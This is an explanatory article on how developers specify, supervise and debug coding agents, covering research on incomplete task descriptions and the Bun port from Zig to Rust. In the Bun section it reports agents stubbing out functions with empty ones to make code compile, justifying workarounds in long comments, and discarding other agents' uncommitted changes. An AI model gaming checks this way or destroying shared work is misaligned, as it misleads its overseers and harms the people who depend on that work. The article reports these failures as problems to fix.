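# Dividing software work between people and coding agents: specifying tasks, supervising agents and diagnosing their errors

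## What a coding agent does and what is left to the developer

A coding agent is a program that carries out software tasks by running a language model in a loop with tools. The model, which has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, supplies the next step. The tools let the agent read files, run commands, edit code and react to the results. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Earlier assistants suggested a line or a short passage, and the programmer decided where to put it. An agent takes a task in ordinary language and may work through many steps before a person looks at the outcome.

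The most detailed figures on who decides what come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). A message from a person typically set off around ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than a hundred. The percentages are rough, since a language model sorted the decisions by reading the transcripts, and they come from the company that sells the product.

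### One bug report, step by step

In an invented example, a web shop offers free shipping on orders of €50 or more, counted before any discount. Customer service files a bug report about a customer who ordered goods for €54, used a 10% discount code and still had to pay for shipping. A developer pastes the report into a coding agent and asks for a fix.

The agent first reads the task. Its input contains the bug report, a description of the available tools and often an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, where developers keep standing advice about the project. The specification is all the material that sets out what to build, within what limits, and how someone will judge the result. The developer can still change any of it easily at this point, but it is harder to see how the agent has interpreted it unless the developer asks for a restatement.

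The model next writes a request to search the shop's files for the word "shipping". The software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. Every later action works the same way. The agent decides what to search for, which files to open and when it has seen enough. A developer watching the screen sees the agent's commands, but nothing there shows that the agent did not open the file that matters in this example.

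The search finds a line that compares `amount_due`, the price after discounts, with 50. The order record also has a field called `subtotal`, and the agent plans to compare that instead. Many tools can show the plan and wait for approval, and the developer can then correct it or ask a question. This plan is short and sounds right, so a hurried reader would probably approve it.

The agent edits the line and adds a test, which is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected value. Depending on the settings, the tool prompts the developer for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. The developer's response is called an action approval. The developer can also intervene by stopping the agent, redirecting it or taking over before it has finished.

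Then the agent runs the tests and reads the results. It chooses which tests to run and how to interpret any failures. After a failure, it usually goes back to searching or editing. Here all the tests pass, including the new one with a €54 order and a 10% discount code. The agent reports that it has found the cause, corrected it and confirmed the correction.

The developer can then read the diff, a line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes. In a team, the change normally goes into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. The developer can also read the trajectory, an ordered record of all the run's messages, commands, results and edits.

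The correction is wrong because `subtotal` in this shop excludes value-added tax. At a rate of 20%, goods for €54 have a subtotal of €45, so the customer from the bug report would still pay for shipping. Customers who order goods for between €50 and €60 without a code would also pay for it, although they had free shipping before the agent's change. The new test did not catch this because its made-up product is untaxed, as are the products in the shop's older tests.

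### Why the errors look plausible

Many coding agents now run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. These steps let the model compare two approaches, or notice a contradiction and turn back, and a good agent might well have opened the definition of `subtotal`. But the model also produces these steps by continuing earlier text, and a guess can look the same as a finding. "The subtotal holds the order value before discounts" reads the same whether the agent looked up the definition or inferred it from the name.

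Once that sentence is in the text, it is part of the input for everything the agent writes afterward. The plan, the edited line, the test and the final summary all build on it, so they agree with one another, and a reader can easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

The context window, the limit on how much text a model can take into account at one time, adds to the problem. It has to hold the task, the instruction file, the opened files, command output and the model's own earlier steps. A large code base does not fit, so the agent works from the parts it has opened. In a long session the window fills up and the software has to drop or summarise older material. A condition that the developer stated in the first message can then lose its detail or vanish. A quarter of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) had lost progress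 after unexpected context resets.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an essay on what research on coding agents neglects, describe a pattern they call the "clarification spiral". An agent starts to build on a wrong assumption about what the user wants. The user rejects the result and adds a requirement, and the next version brings a new misunderstanding. They also argue that tests which an agent writes together with its code are not independent evidence, because the developer now has to check whether the tests express the intention as well. The web shop is a case of this: one assumption about `subtotal` shaped both the code and the test. (Test exploitation, where an agent makes the tests pass without doing what they were meant to check, is a different failure.)

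Diagnosing such an error means finding both the code defect, here the comparison with an untaxed amount, and the process fault, which is the reason the agent produced the defect. In this case, the agent made a false assumption about a field whose definition it never opened. Other process faults include missing requirements and misread tool results.

Fixing the defect takes a minute but doesn't remove its cause, so the next task that involves prices can go wrong in the same way. A line in the instruction file about which fields include tax would help, and so would test products that carry tax. The same defect could also have come from a bug report that named the wrong field, in which case the remedy would be up to whoever writes the reports. The diff is identical in both cases, so somebody has to look at what the agent received and what it did with it to find the cause.

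### How much developers have delegated

Use of agents grew quickly between 2025 and 2026, though estimates of the level differ between surveys. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of respondents said they used AI agents at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports 59% in a smaller follow-up of 1,100 respondents in late April 2026. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. In the follow-up, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

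JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a much higher figure in a survey of more than 15,000 people. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Some of the difference is probably due to who answered. JetBrains counted people in programming jobs and weighted the answers by region and other characteristics, while Stack Overflow's follow-up also included students, researchers and executives.

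Neither company drew a random sample. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual survey, which the site advertises mainly through its own channels. The 2026 annual survey's figure of 65.9%, reported in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, does not extend the series because it covers coding assistants and agents together.

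Developers can use an agent every day and still write a good deal of code by hand. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated on average that agents had fully written about 47% of their code from the previous month, and that they themselves had written about 38% with some AI assistance and 27% without any. The shares total more than 100% because respondents picked ranges. Only about 22% of developers put the agents' share above 80%.

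The self-reported figures from companies that build the models are higher. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described that code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" (Singh, *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*).

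Fortune (2026) cites a study of code outside these companies, published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI had written about 29% of the US Python functions examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is a reason not to treat the companies' numbers as typical, though the figure is older and covers a different population, so it does not refute them.

The share of code that agents write also doesn't measure their share of the work, because people still choose the tasks and answer for the results. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

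### Half the time and four times in five

How much checking the results need depends on how often agents fail. The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its headline figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure. It introduces such figures as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete", which is too generous for a 50% success rate.

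The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is much shorter. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and the curve has roughly this form:

odds of success = (H / t)^k

Here t is the length of the task, H is the length at which success and failure are equally likely, and k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. If k is 1, the odds halve whenever the length doubles, so the agent reaches four to one at a quarter of H. If H is 12 hours, the agent therefore succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks and 95% of the time on tasks of about 38 minutes. If success falls off more gently, with k at 0.5, the task length for 80% success drops to a sixteenth of H, or 45 minutes. The gap is wide because an agent with a gentle slope fails a fair number of short tasks and completes some very long ones. These values of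 k are illustrations, not measurements of any model.

If a developer gives an agent twenty tasks of the length it completes 50% of the time, about ten will fail, and nobody would accept such results unchecked. At the 80% length, about four will fail, but the final message may read the same for all twenty. A benchmark has a scoring program to identify the four failures, whereas in ordinary work a person has to find them or deal with the consequences later. The problem is worse when tasks depend on one another. If each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the rest, all five succeed in only about a third of cases.

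Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of sessions on the company's most open-ended internal tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A Claude model judged whether each session succeeded.

There is some evidence that a user's expertise affects how often a coding agent succeeds. In the analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task by how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A session counted as a verified success if there was hard evidence of success, such as passing tests or committed work. Sessions with users rated as novices met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The ratings of expertise and success came from the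 same transcripts, so a session that happened to go smoothly may have made its user look more expert, and the true effect could be smaller.

The developer still needs four skills. Specifying means saying beforehand what to build and how to judge it. In the web shop, one sentence about tax would have been enough. Intervening means stopping or redirecting the agent while it works, for instance when its plan mentions `subtotal`. Reviewing means checking the finished change closely enough to notice that the test product has no tax. Diagnosing means tracing the angry customer's complaint back to the field definition that the agent never opened.

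## Incomplete task descriptions: experiments on what agents do when information is missing

The agent in the web shop went wrong because the bug report didn't mention tax, and the agent neither looked up the field nor asked about it. Such a task is underspecified, meaning its description leaves open a choice that affects whether the result is right. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have measured the effect of such gaps by removing information from complete task descriptions and comparing how often agents succeed with and without it.

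### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a design that later studies have reused. The researchers started with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each report comes with tests that a correct change must pass, and human reviewers had judged that each report gave enough information to solve the problem. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarize each report, keeping the general problem but leaving out the important details. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original wording. One summary, for example, described a method that fails on a certain kind of input in Python 3 but left out the method's name.

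The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they received the full report and the developers' discussion of it. In the second, they received only the summary. In the third, they received the summary and had to question a simulated user, because otherwise they would have asked no questions on most tasks. The simulated user was GPT-4o, which had the full report and a list of the files that needed changing. It answered only from that material and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

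All six models solved more tasks when they could ask a user questions than when they had only the summary, by up to 74% in relative terms, but none matched its success rate with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89% of that rate. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Meta's Llama 3.1 54%. In absolute terms, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the tasks when it could ask questions, and Haiku 26.8%. The paper is inconsistent about Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate is 41.8% in the text but about 62% going by a table of results by question type.

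The summaries leave out more than incomplete reports usually do in practice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real reports that reviewers had marked as incomplete, and the real ones contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem. The simulated user may also have been more cooperative than a real one. On the other hand, the experiments could understate the effect of missing information, since the reports are public and a model that saw the fixes in training can do without the details. Given a summary about how a program reads two-digit years, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder guessed the right fix without exploring much of the code. It cited internet standards from memory, concluded that the program's cutoff year was arbitrary and changed it.

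### How often agents ask

When the prompt did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each agent either a full report or a summary, and invited it to ask questions. The invitations ranged in strength from a suggestion to ask short questions if anything was unclear to a warning that even minor ambiguities could affect the outcome. A good agent would ask about the summaries and start work straight away on the full reports.

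| Model | Mild invitation: no question about a summary | Mild invitation: needless question about a full report | Strong invitation: no question about a summary | Strong invitation: needless question about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
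| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of report apart without asking more needless questions. Llama asked about nearly everything under the strong wording, whether or not anything was missing, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more the researchers encouraged it to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the two best models in the group at programming. Being good at writing code evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing that a description is incomplete. The experiment counted only questions from the first three turns, so it would have missed any asked later.

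These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. It may also help to separate the search for missing information from the coding, as Edwards and Schuster (2026) did in the system they built for *Ask or Assume?*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of the tasks in a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, significantly more than a standard single-agent setup.

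### Which questions help

An agent that asks questions can still ask about the wrong thing. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) studies this with 750 small programming problems, each made unclear in three ways: removing the goal, removing technical constraints, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Three senior software engineers checked the resulting 2,250 tasks and threw out or rewrote about 12% of them. Most of the scores concern the agent's questions rather than its code.

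GPT-5-Coder, the best of eleven systems, asked about 66% of the missing constraints in its first reply and recovered 95% over a longer conversation with a scripted user. It took an average of 1.5 turns to clarify a constraint, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder, the slowest. Li and colleagues also report that agents particularly struggled with vague terms. This seems plausible, because a missing constraint can leave an obvious gap, while an agent can still assign a meaning to a vague term and proceed. Li and colleagues write that GPT-5-Coder led the first-reply ranking for constraints by about 20 percentage points, but their table shows a lead of three.

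Neither experiment shows which missing details do the most damage. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), two of whom had worked on the 2025 experiment, started from reviewers' notes on 112 seriously incomplete reports and sorted the gaps into six categories:

- error information, such as the message that appears when the program crashes
- the expected behavior
- details of how to implement the change
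- external references
- steps for reproducing the problem
- software versions and settings

They then produced versions of the SWE-bench reports that lacked one or more of these categories and ran an agent on 700 of them, using a mid-sized open model. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7%. Error information had the strongest association with success, followed by implementation details and then expected behavior, though this order is only a rough guide because the uncertainty ranges overlap. An error message often names the file and line where the program failed, which narrows the search. They also argue that the details people leave out most often are not the ones that matter most, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which of error information and expected behavior is missing from 65% of reports and which from 33%.

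The researchers used these results to train a small model, CLARITI, whose only job is to ask questions before the agent starts. During training, it received a reward for each set of questions:

reward = ¼ × (new + specific + answerable + relevant)

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The first is lower when the report already contains the answers, and the second is lower when the questions would fit almost any report. The third is the share of questions whose answers are in the full report, and the fourth is higher for questions about the categories that mattered most. A set of questions that scored too low on one part scored zero on the later parts.

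| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | none |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by three tasks out of 250, so they performed about equally well, but CLARITI took up less of the user's time. It closed about three quarters of the performance gap between the shortened and the full reports. It asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. In one case where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked none.

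Agents gain little from asking questions that users can't answer. When the researchers trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, it asked 2.5 questions per task and the agent solved 24.4%, barely more than with no questions. Among the general models, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the share of answerable ones fell. Asking the agent to search the code first would probably lead to better questions. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to do this in the 2025 experiment, and got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six.

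### When the user doesn't know either

In all these experiments, somebody has the missing information and only has to pass it on, which is often not the case in practice. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a retry charges the customer twice. The owner doesn't know this and would confidently say yes to a question such as "Should I retry after a timeout?", so the agent has to read the logs to discover the problem.

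Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

TiGanEval is a benchmark with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five fixed requirements, all of which the agent can work out from the code, the records or experiments it can run. The opening instruction comes from a simulated user who understands only part of the problem and may be wrong about its cause. It covers at most two requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. If the agent's first version fails, the user sees a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The agent has four attempts.

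Eight of the newest models finished 61% to 83% of the tasks at the first attempt when given complete instructions, but only 3% to 28% when given partial ones. Each model's score fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 64.1% to 10.9%. The best model with partial instructions, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, went from 81.3% to 28.1%, and finished only 62.5% even after four attempts with feedback. These losses are larger than a typical developer should expect, because the researchers built every task around a gap.

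The agents mostly had the evidence but misused it. The researchers audited 100 failed runs from all twelve models they had tested, including four small ones that failed at almost everything. In 25 runs, the agent made up its own rule instead of using one the project documented, and in 21, a test run showed the violation but the agent never corrected it. In another 11, it fixed the case the user had complained about but left the underlying rule broken. In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

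### How much the wording matters

All of these studies change the description but keep the task the same. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) instead looks for features that distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, using existing runs of Qwen3-Coder-480B on 45,769 tasks from 1,553 code repositories, with an average of 4.8 attempts per task. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none, and 17.7% on some attempts but not others.

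The researchers described each task with 54 measurements of the correct change, the repository and the text of the report, and trained statistical models to predict success from them. Given one task that the agent solves and one that it doesn't, their model ranks the two correctly 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.863). The strongest predictors were how many separate places in the code the correct change touches and how large the repository is. The wording of the report made a noticeable difference mainly among tasks of medium difficulty.

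Al-Haque and Johnson's measurements of the text capture its length, grammar and ambiguous references, but not whether a necessary fact is missing. A short, clear sentence such as "Add a retry module to pay again" would do well on most of them. The results therefore don't show that descriptions matter little, and are a better argument against polishing the prose of a request than against adding facts to it. They also suggest splitting up a change that affects many places, although a developer can only estimate the number of places beforehand, since the researchers counted them in the finished solution.

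### Eight choices in one request

"Add CSV export to the orders page" is another clear sentence. CSV is a simple text format for tables, which spreadsheet programs can open. In this invented example, the request comes from the accounts team of the web shop, which wants to add up the month's revenue. The agent that receives it has to decide:

- which orders to export: those on the screen, those that match the current filter, or all of them
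- whether a row stands for an order or for one item in an order
- which columns to include, and whether customers' names and addresses are among them
- whether the amounts include tax and discounts
- which time zone to use for the dates
- which characters separate the columns and mark the decimals
- who may download the file
- what to do when there are 200,000 orders

A good agent will get most of these right. Suppose it guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, and that the guesses are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all eight are right is then

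0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

More than half of the exports would have at least one error. The chance of an export having no errors rises to 0.9^4, or about 66%, if the request specifies four of the choices, and to 81% if it specifies six.

The result depends a good deal on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If one misunderstanding caused all the mistakes, so that the agent got either everything right or everything wrong, the chance of a fully correct export would be 90%. If the agent never made more than one mistake per export, the chance would be only 20%. The TiGanEval results allow a rough check. With partial instructions, MiMo-V2.6-Pro met 69.4% of the individual requirements. If these successes had been independent, it would have met all five requirements in about 16% of the tasks, but it did so in 28.1%. Mistakes therefore seem to cluster, partly because some tasks are harder than others.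 The formula underestimates the success rate here, though the drop from 69% to 28% is still large.

### A specification for the export

The developer can settle the choices in advance. The specification below has a goal, non-goals (things the agent should leave out), limits on which files may change, acceptance criteria (checkable conditions the result must meet), and points at which the agent should stop and ask. As in the earlier example, `subtotal` excludes the 20% tax.

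| Part | Line in the specification | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The accounts team can download all orders that match the current filter, to add up monthly revenue. | The file contains only the 50 orders on the screen. |
| Non-goal | No Excel format, scheduled exports or new filters. | The agent builds extra features that someone has to review and maintain. |
| Non-goal | No names, addresses or e-mail addresses of customers. | Personal data ends up on the accounts team's laptops. |
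| Files | Change only the `orders/` folder and its tests. | The agent "corrects" a price calculation that the checkout also uses. |
| Criterion | One row per order, with number, date, status and total. | An order with three items appears three times, and its total counts three times in the sum. |
| Criterion | The total is the price of the goods after discounts, including tax. Goods for €54 with a 10% code give €48.60. | The agent exports `subtotal`, which is €45. |
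| Criterion | Dates are in Vienna time. An order from 00:30 on 1 March counts as March. | The server's clock is an hour behind, so the order falls into February. |
| Criterion | Separators and decimals match the attached sample file. | The accounts team's spreadsheet reads the amounts as text and can't add them up. |
| Criterion | A user without the accounts role gets an error, even at the download address itself. | The agent hides the button, but anyone with the link can still download the file. |
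| Criterion | An export of 200,000 orders finishes in under a minute. | The export works with the ten orders in the test data and times out in the real shop. |
| Stop and ask | If more than one field could be the total, list them and ask. | The agent picks a field by its name. |
| Stop and ask | If the order data contain a case that these lines don't cover, describe it and ask before writing code. | The agent settles the case silently. |

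The developer chose the figures in the criteria, so a test based on them, unlike the test for free shipping, doesn't depend on how the agent interpreted a field name. When an older version of the program exists, developers can use its test suite for much of this work.

The last line is there because the developer has forgotten that some customers returned part of an order and received a partial refund. The specification doesn't settle whether the total should reflect this. An agent that looks through the order records will find the status `partially_refunded`, and it has been instructed to bring this up, but it may not. Even with the strongest invitation to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 started work on 18% of the summaries without asking one.

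### What a detailed specification costs

The experiments that removed details from task descriptions are also evidence that detailed specifications help. In the 2026 study of 700 reports, agents succeeded nearly twice as often with the complete versions. But these experiments measure the effect of removing facts, so they don't show that a long description is better than a short one with the same facts.

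Even with a complete specification, the newest models in TiGanEval failed on 17% to 39% of the tasks at the first attempt. Having the agent write its own plan first didn't make up for missing information. Liu and colleagues gave three models partial instructions and had them plan in one phase and carry out the plan in another. With planning, the share of tasks finished stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. The planning method was simple and nobody corrected the plans, whereas developers who work with plans usually read them.

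The same experiment is also somewhat relevant to instruction files. One group of agents received standing advice to treat the user's request as evidence, inspect the project and decide what the result must contain. Another was told to treat the request as the complete specification and infer nothing further. The first group met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first attempt, depending on the model. General advice can therefore change an agent's behavior considerably, but few people would write the second kind, so the benefit over an ordinary setup is probably smaller. The comparison also doesn't test the usual contents of an AGENTS.md file, such as build commands and style rules. The unanswerable questions in the CLARITI study suggest that irrelevant text in such a file can do harm.

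Some teams go further and work specification-first. They agree on a written specification before the agent writes any code, and when the requirements change, they change the document first. Critics object that a specification that leaves nothing open is already a program, but in a language no computer can check. It would take as much work to write as the code, and it can contain mistakes of its own. This objection is partly right for the CSV export. An experienced programmer might write the export in an hour or two, and finding out from the accounts team what they need could take half that time.

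However, much of that time goes into decisions that a programmer writing the code by hand would also have to make. The specification can leave out what the agent will find in the project, which was the case for about half of the later requirements in the real conversations. It can also leave out choices that are easy to change later, such as the order of the columns. The tax rule and the access rule belong in the specification even if there is time for nothing else, because a mistake in either can go unnoticed for months.

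The alternative is to write one sentence, look at the result and complain about whatever is wrong. This takes less work at the start, but TiGanEval indicates that agents are bad at learning from complaints. When the simulated user reported a problem, the newest models fixed it at the next attempt in 45% of cases, at the one after that in another 15%, and at neither in the remaining 40%. Yet the same models met 84% of those unfixed requirements when the complete instruction had stated them from the start. The complaint described a consequence, such as a double charge, while the instruction contained the rule that each order is charged exactly once. A developer who has skipped the specification can still write down the rule when the first complaint comes in. For example, "totals include tax" applies to every order in the file, whereas an agent told that "the total for order 1207 is wrong" may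 repair only that order.

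## The port of Bun from Zig to Rust: existing code and tests as the specification

The dozen-line specification for the CSV export left out partial refunds. A developer porting a working program to another programming language starts with a fuller specification, because the program already contains thousands of decisions about such details and its tests record many of them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner ported Bun, which had 535,496 lines of Zig code, to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer supervising the work, with up to 64 agents running at a time.

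Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and combines source files for delivery to a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He discloses this at the top of his account.

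He ported Bun because it kept having memory errors. In Zig, the programmer has to specify when the program frees each piece of memory. If the programmer forgets, the program uses more and more memory. If the program frees memory too early, or twice, it can crash or overwrite other data. Bun is especially prone to these errors because its JavaScript engine manages memory automatically while the Zig code around it doesn't. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler (which turns source code into a program a computer can run) rejects most of these errors and adds the code that frees memory.

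Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the port, with no time for other improvements. So he had planned to enforce stricter rules in the Zig code instead, until he decided to spend a week trying the new model.

### What Sumner decided and what the agents did

Sumner decided at the start to port everything at once and to make the Rust code look like a mechanical conversion of the Zig code, with the same architecture. The second decision probably mattered more for checking the port, because if agents improve the design while they translate, a reviewer can't easily tell a deliberate change from a mistake.

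Sumner then talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a file called PORTING.md. According to Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the file has about 600 lines. For example, it bans several popular Rust libraries because Bun has its own way of handling files and networks. Other agents worked out how long the program needs each piece of memory and recorded this in a table. Sumner read PORTING.md and the table himself.

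The trial run covered three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more compared it with the original and looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents did not see the first agent's reasoning, so a guess in it couldn't mislead them, although agents running the same model may still overlook the same things. The reviewers caught one bug in code that the compiler had accepted. The code called a C library to close a connection, but Rust freed the memory involved before the library closed it.

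About two minutes into the full run, some agents began to disrupt others by running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes in their shared working copy of the project. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands in the agents' instructions, then split the work among four copies with 16 agents each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of the code worked at that stage.

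The next tasks were to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. Sumner had asked the agents to get the code to compile, and some did so by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The agents then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the build servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code. On Debian Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests ran.

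He used about 50 workflows in all, which are scripts that distribute tasks to agents and pass the results to other agents. When something went wrong, he usually corrected the process fault (in the sense of the web shop example) by changing the workflow, and left the code to the agents.

Sumner also read a lot of the Rust code next to the original, but he can't have read all of it. The port added about a million lines, which would take roughly 1,700 hours to read at ten lines a minute. He mostly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences and following the guide.

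The model usage before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, or 16 cents per added line. That excludes Sumner's time and the later repairs, which included 11 rounds of automated security review.

### The old program as a test oracle

A test oracle is what a tester uses to determine the correct output, such as a standard, a person or an older program. Bun's tests could check both versions because the team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and one misunderstanding could have caused errors in both the program and its test.

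An older program can also serve directly as the oracle. In differential testing, a tester runs two or more implementations on the same inputs and compares the outputs. *CLIR* (2026), a paper on testing compilers, lists uses ranging from Java to deep-learning software. Because nobody has to work out the right answer for each input, a script can try millions.

In an invented example, the web shop has an old program in Python that splits a discount across the items of an order. A written request to "split the discount evenly" would leave open what happens to a leftover cent. The old program divides the amount in cents by the number of items and hands out the remaining cents one by one, starting with the first item. An agent ports it to Rust line by line, and the developer runs both versions:

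| Discount and number of items | Old program in Python | Port in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| €10.00, 4 items | 2.50, 2.50, 2.50, 2.50 | the same |
| €10.00, 3 items | 3.34, 3.33, 3.33 | the same |
| −€10.00, 3 items (a refund) | −3.33, −3.33, −3.34 | −3.33, −3.33, −3.33 |
| €10.00, no items | stops with an error | stops with an error |

The second row shows what happens to the leftover cent. The third reveals a mistake that is hard to see in the code because the two versions look almost identical. When Python divides −1,000 cents by 3, it rounds down to −334 and has two cents left to hand out. Rust rounds toward zero, to −333, leaving a remainder of −1 cent that the code never hands out. The developer finds the mistake only if the inputs include a refund.

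The last row counts as a match, although the shop would probably prefer no error. Comparing a new program with an old one can only show that the new one behaves the same, including where the old one is wrong. It doesn't show whether anyone can read the new code. A tester can measure speed and memory use on both versions, but that requires separate tests and a decision about what is good enough.

Sumner's agents compared the source code of the two versions of Bun, and the tests compared the new version's output with expected values, most of which people had written earlier. Sumner doesn't describe feeding large numbers of generated inputs to both versions.

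### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in the discount example.

In one regression, a line that checked an assumption also added a file to a list. Zig runs the whole line in every version of the program, but Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, so the file was no longer added. Live reloading then failed in some web projects, though it kept working in the developers' own version. In another regression, the Rust code crashed on text with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig code had ignored the last byte.

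A third came from a placeholder that the port had never replaced. It lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust stopped the program at that point, whereas the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the list.

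A test can also fail because the new program is better. One of Bun's tests checked that opening a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep produced an error, because the old version couldn't handle it. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully. Someone then had to decide that the expected result was out of date.

The move to Rust didn't completely solve memory safety either. Rust programmers can mark code as `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler can't check. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in `unsafe` blocks, often because they called C or C++ code. Errors are common where Rust connects to these languages. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports 284 defects that AI agents found in 16 widely used Rust packages connected to C or C++ code. Of these, 225 were undefined behavior,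 where the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does.

### A compiler written from scratch

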